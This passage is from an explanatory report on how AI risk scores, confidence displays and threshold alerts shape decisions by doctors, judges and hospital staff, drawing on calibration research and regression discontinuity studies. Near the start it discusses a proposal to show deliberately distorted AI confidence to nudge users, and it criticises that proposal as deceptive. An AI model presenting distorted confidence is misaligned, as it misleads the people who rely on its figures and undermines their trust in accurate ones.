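The distortion could also change decisions at thresholds other than 50%. The hypothetical clinic refers patients whose chance of disease is 20% or more. A patient with a 21% chance is more likely to be healthy than ill, so the formula would exaggerate the evidence that she is healthy and display 9%. Her doctor would then send her home, even though her true probability is above the threshold.

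The obvious objection to displaying distorted confidence is that it deceives users. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead people and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. In its defence, they suggest that it could nudge people who do not fully understand what 70% means. But a doctor needs the true value to combine it with other evidence, repeat it to a patient or compare it with a threshold. If she discovers the distortion, she may also stop trusting accurate numbers. A designer who wants people to take good advice more seriously can make the recommendation more prominent without changing the number.

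Even without deception, calibration alone may not be enough. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that when the AI's confidence and a person's own judgement are poorly aligned, there are situations where even a rational person cannot make the best decisions from calibrated confidence, however carefully she uses it. Here is an invented example for 800 patients at the clinic.

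| AI's probability | Doctor's impression | Patients | Number ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Looks ill | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 5% | Looks healthy | 360 | 8 | 2% |
| 15% | Looks ill | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 15% | Looks healthy | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 400 patients to whom it gives a 5% risk are ill, as are 60 of the 400 to whom it gives a 15% risk. But among patients who look ill to the doctor, those with the *lower* AI score are more likely to be ill. This could happen if a low-scoring patient looks ill to the doctor only when she notices a serious symptom that the software does not record.

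At a threshold of 20%, the clinic should refer only the 40 patients in the first row. No sensible doctor would guess this, because it means referring patients at 5% and sending home similar-looking patients at 15%. Whether she refers nobody or everyone who looks ill, the clinic loses £4,000 on average compared with the best rule.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proposes that confidence should be *human-aligned*. Roughly, among cases a person judges equally likely, those with higher AI confidence should turn out true more often. In data from four tasks, people made better decisions where the AI's confidence was more closely aligned, although four tasks are too few to rule out other explanations. A later theoretical paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), finds that perfect alignment also makes it quicker to learn how best to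 use the AI.

The clinic could fix the problem without distorting anything. The doctor would enter her impression first, and the software would combine it with its own evidence and display 30%, 2%, 18% or 12%. These figures are also calibrated, and she can compare them directly with the 20% threshold.

### How to test a borderline warning

The experiments with the most relevant evidence differ in how they treat uncertain cases.

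| Experiment | Participants | Results for uncertain cases | Main limitation for borderline warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 | Separate, in five bands of actual confidence | Few decisions in each band |
| Loconte and colleagues | 373 | Separate, at five displayed levels | Confidence unrelated to accuracy |
| Poelitz and colleagues | 210 | Separate, for moves with and without a hedge | Hedges used either the correct answers or a very weak signal |
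| Wu and colleagues | 304 | Separate, by wording | Measured belief change, not accuracy |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 50 per task | Averaged with all other cases | No test of true and exaggerated figures near 50% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 27, 100 and 80 | Averaged with all other cases | Small groups |

Averaging over all cases can hide the effect of a warning on borderline ones. Suppose 6% of cases are borderline, and a warning raises the accuracy of decisions about them from 60% to 70%. If overall accuracy was 90% without the warning, it rises only to 90.6%. An experiment that compares overall accuracy would need about 38,000 decisions per group to detect this reliably. An experiment that compares only borderline cases would need about 350 decisions about them per group, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

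If participants were shown more borderline cases, so that half of all cases carried a warning, they might start to ignore the warnings, as hospital staff do with frequent alarms. Keeping warnings to a realistic 6% of cases would require each group to make about 5,800 decisions, for example 58 people judging 100 cases each.

Experiments can also have too few borderline cases because their signals are too clear. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people can learn to reinterpret misleading confidence scores. In its standard condition, an ideal observer could use the scores to tell, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right. Only about 6% of the scores would fall between 44% and 56%.

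A good experiment would show every participant the same cases, categories, scores and thresholds, and vary only the warnings. It would need at least three groups:

- no warnings
- warnings on the cases that plausible input errors are most likely to flip
- the same number of warnings on cases chosen at random

Comparing the group given targeted warnings with the group given none would measure the total effect of targeted warnings. The group given random warnings would show how much of that effect comes from people becoming more careful in general. Poelitz and colleagues had no random-warning group, although their uncertainty signal was so weak that they came close to having one by accident.

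Participants also need a useful way to respond. In a medical version, they could pay a small part of their earnings for a more accurate blood pressure reading. The researchers would need to know in advance which cases the new reading would move to a different category. They could then record how often participants buy a reading, whether they buy one more often in those cases, and how much their final decisions improve after subtracting the cost of the readings.

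In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks the 600 cases with warnings finds 180 category changes, while a reviewer who checks 600 cases at random would find about 13. The experiment would test how close real people come to 180, and whether they become less careful about the cases without a warning.

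## What happens to people just above and just below a threshold

A hospital that alerts staff at a score of 65 treats patients at 64.9 and 65.1 differently, although they are practically identical. If their health later differs on average, the alert is the likely reason. *Regression discontinuity* studies use such comparisons to estimate the effect of crossing a threshold. They can use records of real decisions, unlike the experiments on displayed confidence.

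### How the comparison works

Suppose the invented clinic wants to know whether referring patients to a specialist prevents emergency hospital admissions. Comparing everyone it refers with everyone it sends home would be misleading, because the referred patients were sicker to begin with. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) describes a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above the threshold for a scan averaged about 60 years old, and those below it about 50. The age difference was much smaller among patients close to the threshold.

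The clinic therefore looks only at patients near its 20% threshold.

| Predicted risk | Referred | Emergency admission within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | No | 12% |
| 17% | No | 13% |
| 18% | No | 14% |
| 19% | No | 15% |
| 20% | Yes | 11% |
| 21% | Yes | 12% |
| 22% | Yes | 13% |
| 23% | Yes | 14% |

Below the threshold, emergency admissions rise by one percentage point for each point of risk. On that trend, about 16% of patients at the 20% threshold would have had an emergency admission without a referral. Only 11% did, so referral prevented about five admissions per 100 patients at the threshold. The average admission rates, 13.5% below the threshold and 12.5% above it, differ by only one point because the referred patients had higher risks. Analysts therefore fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

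The main assumption is that, without the referrals, admissions would have changed smoothly across the threshold. Random input errors make this more plausible, because they put people with nearly the same true score on either side by chance. The assumption can fail if staff influence the scores, for example by repeating a blood pressure reading until a patient qualifies, or if something else changes at the same score. Analysts check whether patients' ages or earlier illnesses jump at the threshold, whether scores pile up on one side, and whether apparent effects show up at scores where nothing changes. Passing these checks does not prove that the assumption holds.

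Staff do not always follow the rule. If only half of the clinic's referred patients saw the specialist, and nobody below the threshold did, the five-point effect of crossing the threshold would be divided by one half, giving a ten-point effect for those who went. This division also magnifies the uncertainty. In the study of suspected clots, the 95% interval for the effect on a measure of kidney function was 2.3 units wide for crossing the threshold and 8.9 units wide for the scan itself.

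Even with perfect compliance, the design needs many people near the threshold. With 1,000 patients on each side, the 95% interval around the clinic's estimate would extend about six points either way, too wide to distinguish a five-point reduction from no effect.

The thresholds in the next three studies led to different things.

| Setting | What the professional saw | What changed at the threshold |
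|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, between low and moderate risk | The risk level, without the points | The label |
| Kentucky bail, between moderate and high risk, from June 2011 | The risk level, without the points | The label and a recommendation |
| Virginia sentencing | A box, ticked or empty, with the score on a later page | A recommendation to avoid or shorten imprisonment |
| Stanford Hospital | An alert with instructions | A meeting between nurse and doctor, with a checklist |

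None of the studies describes extra staff or money for people who crossed a threshold, although the hospital alert required time from existing staff.

### Kentucky: the same prediction with a new recommendation

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge usually decides on bail within minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. The officer told the judge only the risk level, which was "low" up to 5 points, "moderate" from 6 to 13 and "high" from 14.

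In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The way points and levels were calculated did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

After the law took effect, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those at 14, of whom only 16% avoided it. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because the label also changed at 14 points and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from about 40% to 60%. Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

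Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level, so part of this increase could have come from judges who began hearing it only afterward. Albright checked this at the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% in the chance of avoiding money bail. This range reflects uncertainty about what the label alone might have done and does not include sampling error. The data cover less than three months before the law.

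The results also show that a small input error could harm a defendant. If a clerk's mistake had turned 13 points into 14, both the label and the recommendation would have changed. The defendant's chance of avoiding money bail would have fallen by about 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on how much of the 12.7-percentage-point gap was due to earlier convictions. The judge, who heard only "high risk", could not have known that the defendant was one point over.

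Most judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation should have had little effect if they had treated it only as information about risk. Albright suggests that it made leniency safer for them, because a judge who followed the recommendation could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. But the Kentucky judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the new law, or to avoid having to give a reason for overriding it.

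In an earlier draft, Albright reported that the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others.

### Virginia: the effect of an empty box

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk checklist for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies, to try to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a low score led to a tick in the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. Judges could find the score itself by turning the pages.

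Defendants who barely qualified for the tick were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In their *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months (standard error 0.81) in a sample of 9,404 people. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.2 to 3.3 months. The average sentence was 10.7 months.

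Yet the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison did not fall after the state introduced the checklist. Suppose 80% of defendants near the threshold used to be imprisoned, and now 77% of those with a tick and 83% of those without one are. The gap is six points, but the average has not changed. Regression discontinuity measures only the gap, so it cannot show whether the tick helped one group or its absence harmed the other. Stevenson and Doleac conclude from the overall figures that judges responded as much to a missing recommendation as to a recommendation.

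Virginia's separate checklist for sex offenders gives more evidence of this. A tick on that checklist *raised* the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Defendants just above the lowest threshold were six percentage points more likely to be imprisoned than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. But average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the checklist was introduced, although it could only recommend longer ones. Some judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them if a lenient decision went wrong.

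Reoffending did not fall either, partly because judges followed the recommendation for only 44% of the drug, theft and fraud defendants who qualified. They were also lenient towards young people, whom the checklist scored as high-risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier imprisonments added only nine. A judge can think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old and still judge the younger defendant's risk correctly.

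The checklist was also poor at ranking people. When one defendant was later convicted of another felony and a second was not, the first had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model from much more information, and its figure was 59%. When scores predict reoffending this poorly, imprisoning one group instead of another can prevent few crimes. In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety.

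### Stanford: an alert that starts a meeting

The Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use, estimates how likely a patient is to become dangerously ill. Stanford Hospital's software calculated it every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, the software sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

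Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients on four general wards in 2021 and 2022. The main analysis covered the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1) in the share who needed an emergency response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

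The checks supported the result. Patients' age and existing illnesses did not jump at the threshold score of 65, and scores did not pile up on either side. In data from patients whose scores staff never saw, there was no clear effect at 65. But the result depends somewhat on how many patients the analysis includes. When it extended to scores more than nine points from the threshold, the interval for the effect included zero.

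It is less clear that patients became healthier. Calling an emergency team and moving a patient to intensive care are staff decisions, and a nurse and doctor who are already discussing the patient may see less need for either. Deaths would be better evidence, but the estimated effect was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, which is far too wide to tell whether the alert saved lives.

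### The dispute over repeated scores

A patient at Stanford could have hundreds of scores, but the analysis needed one per patient. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the first emergency or, if there was none, during the whole stay. This correctly identifies everyone who reached 65. However, an alert changes a patient's care, which can change the later scores and therefore the highest one.

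Here is an invented example in which alerts cut every patient's risk by ten percentage points.

| Highest score | Patients | Would deteriorate without an alert | Actually deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 65 | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| Just above 65, similar patients | 100 | 30% | 20% |
| Just above 65, sicker patients whose scores the alert stopped from rising | 50 | 60% | 50% |

Without the alert, the 50 sicker patients' scores would have reached 80, well above the threshold. With it, their scores stopped just above 65. Of the 150 patients just above the threshold, 45 (30%) deteriorate, the same share as just below it, so the alert seems useless even though it helped everyone who got it.

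Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, derives a formula for this bias. When alerts move later scores in only one direction,

bias = (*J* / *f*₊) · (*m* − μ₀)

Here *f*₊ is the density of patients just above the threshold, and *J* is how far it exceeds the density just below. *m* is the risk the added patients would have had without an alert, and μ₀ is the risk of the patients just below. In the example, the added patients make up a third of those just above, and *m* is 30 points higher than μ₀, so the bias is 10 points.

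The formula also gives a test for bias when alerts only ever lower later scores or only ever raise them. In that case, if equal numbers of patients lie just above and just below the threshold, there is no bias. But alerts might lower some scores and raise others, for example by improving some patients' health while closer monitoring records worse readings for others. The numbers on each side can then match even though the patients differ. In one of Hait's examples, an alert that reduces risk by four points appears to increase it by one, with no pile-up of scores to reveal the problem. Using a narrower range of scores or adjusting for patients' characteristics does not remove the bias.

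Hait uses the Stanford study only as motivation and does not reanalyse its data or show that any real alert has mixed effects on scores. Gallo and colleagues had already raised the problem, arguing that an alert that lowered later scores would make their estimate too small, as in the invented example. They also found little or no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and their highest score, at least among patients within seven points of the threshold. Hait reports that Gallo's team and Goulden discussed this timing, and how many points around the threshold to include, in letters published in 2024.

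A short delay is evidence that alerts did not push later scores higher, but it would also occur if alerts stopped scores from rising. Data from unseen scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no alerts were sent that could have changed later scores. The pile-up test is also weak. A rough calculation suggests that, with 603 patients on one side of the threshold and 350 on the other, the test could easily miss a difference of a quarter in the density at the threshold.

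The evidence therefore points more towards a hidden benefit than a false one. But the interval for the main result comes within 0.8 points of zero, so even a small bias in the other direction would leave no clear effect.

Using each patient's first score would avoid the problem, because no alert can have changed it. Hait shows that this recovers the true effect if early and late alerts work equally well. But few hospital patients are likely to arrive with a score near 65, so the estimate would be imprecise. It would be more practical to randomly assign each patient a threshold of 63 or 67 and compare the two groups, without having to choose between first and highest scores.

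### Labels that change little

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System identifies pupils at risk of not graduating. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2023 study by Perdomo and colleagues suggesting that the system had little or no effect on pupils' success. They contrast this with a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advice along with the data, so it does not show that better predictions would have helped in Wisconsin, though advice could plausibly help a student more than a label.

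A label is most likely to change a decision that somebody has to make anyway. Judges had to set bail or pass sentence whatever recommendation was on the form, and following it took no extra work. A teacher who learns that a pupil may drop out doesn't have to make any such decision, and she still has to find the time and money to help.

Recommendations can have little effect even when people see them while making a decision. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which a tool showed caseworkers which employment programme it recommended for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. In Kentucky, by contrast, a law backed the recommendation, and judges had to explain any departure from it.

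Changing decisions is not enough to improve results. In Virginia, judges changed their sentences, but the checklist hardly distinguished people who would reoffend from those who would not. At Stanford, the alert gave staff an immediate task for a patient who might be getting worse. These explanations are tentative because the settings differ in many other ways. The Kentucky study is the best evidence that the form of the output matters, because it covers the same kind of decision, with the same points, before and after the recommendation.

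### Effects away from the threshold and other warnings

The effect at the threshold can differ greatly from the effect elsewhere. At the invented clinic, referring a patient with a 20% risk costs as much on average as sending her home, so a study that counted every cost would find no net benefit at that threshold. But referring a patient with a 50% risk saves £300 on average. So finding no effect at a well-chosen threshold is not a reason to abandon the system.

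Estimating effects further from the threshold requires a different comparison. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants before and after the law, using high-risk defendants to account for other changes over time. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by about 15 percentage points even for people accused of minor offences who scored 0, whose low risk must have been obvious to the judge.

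Regression discontinuity also cannot show whether a different message would have worked better. Every Stanford patient whose score reached 65 set off the same kind of alert, so the study compares that alert with none, not with one that gave the margin or suggested repeating a doubtful measurement. The court studies also do not show whether seeing the score makes judges treat people on either side of a threshold more alike. Virginia's judges could look up the score and Kentucky's could not, but they were making different decisions about different defendants.

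Borderline warnings have a threshold of their own, so an organisation that uses them could study them in the same way. If a system warns whenever the chance of a category change is above 10%, cases at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical, but only the second gets a warning. Comparing such cases would show whether the warning leads people to check the inputs and correct more mistakes. It would not show what the warning does at the centre of the range, where the chance of a change is 50%. To learn that, the organisation would have to withhold the warning from some of those cases at random.
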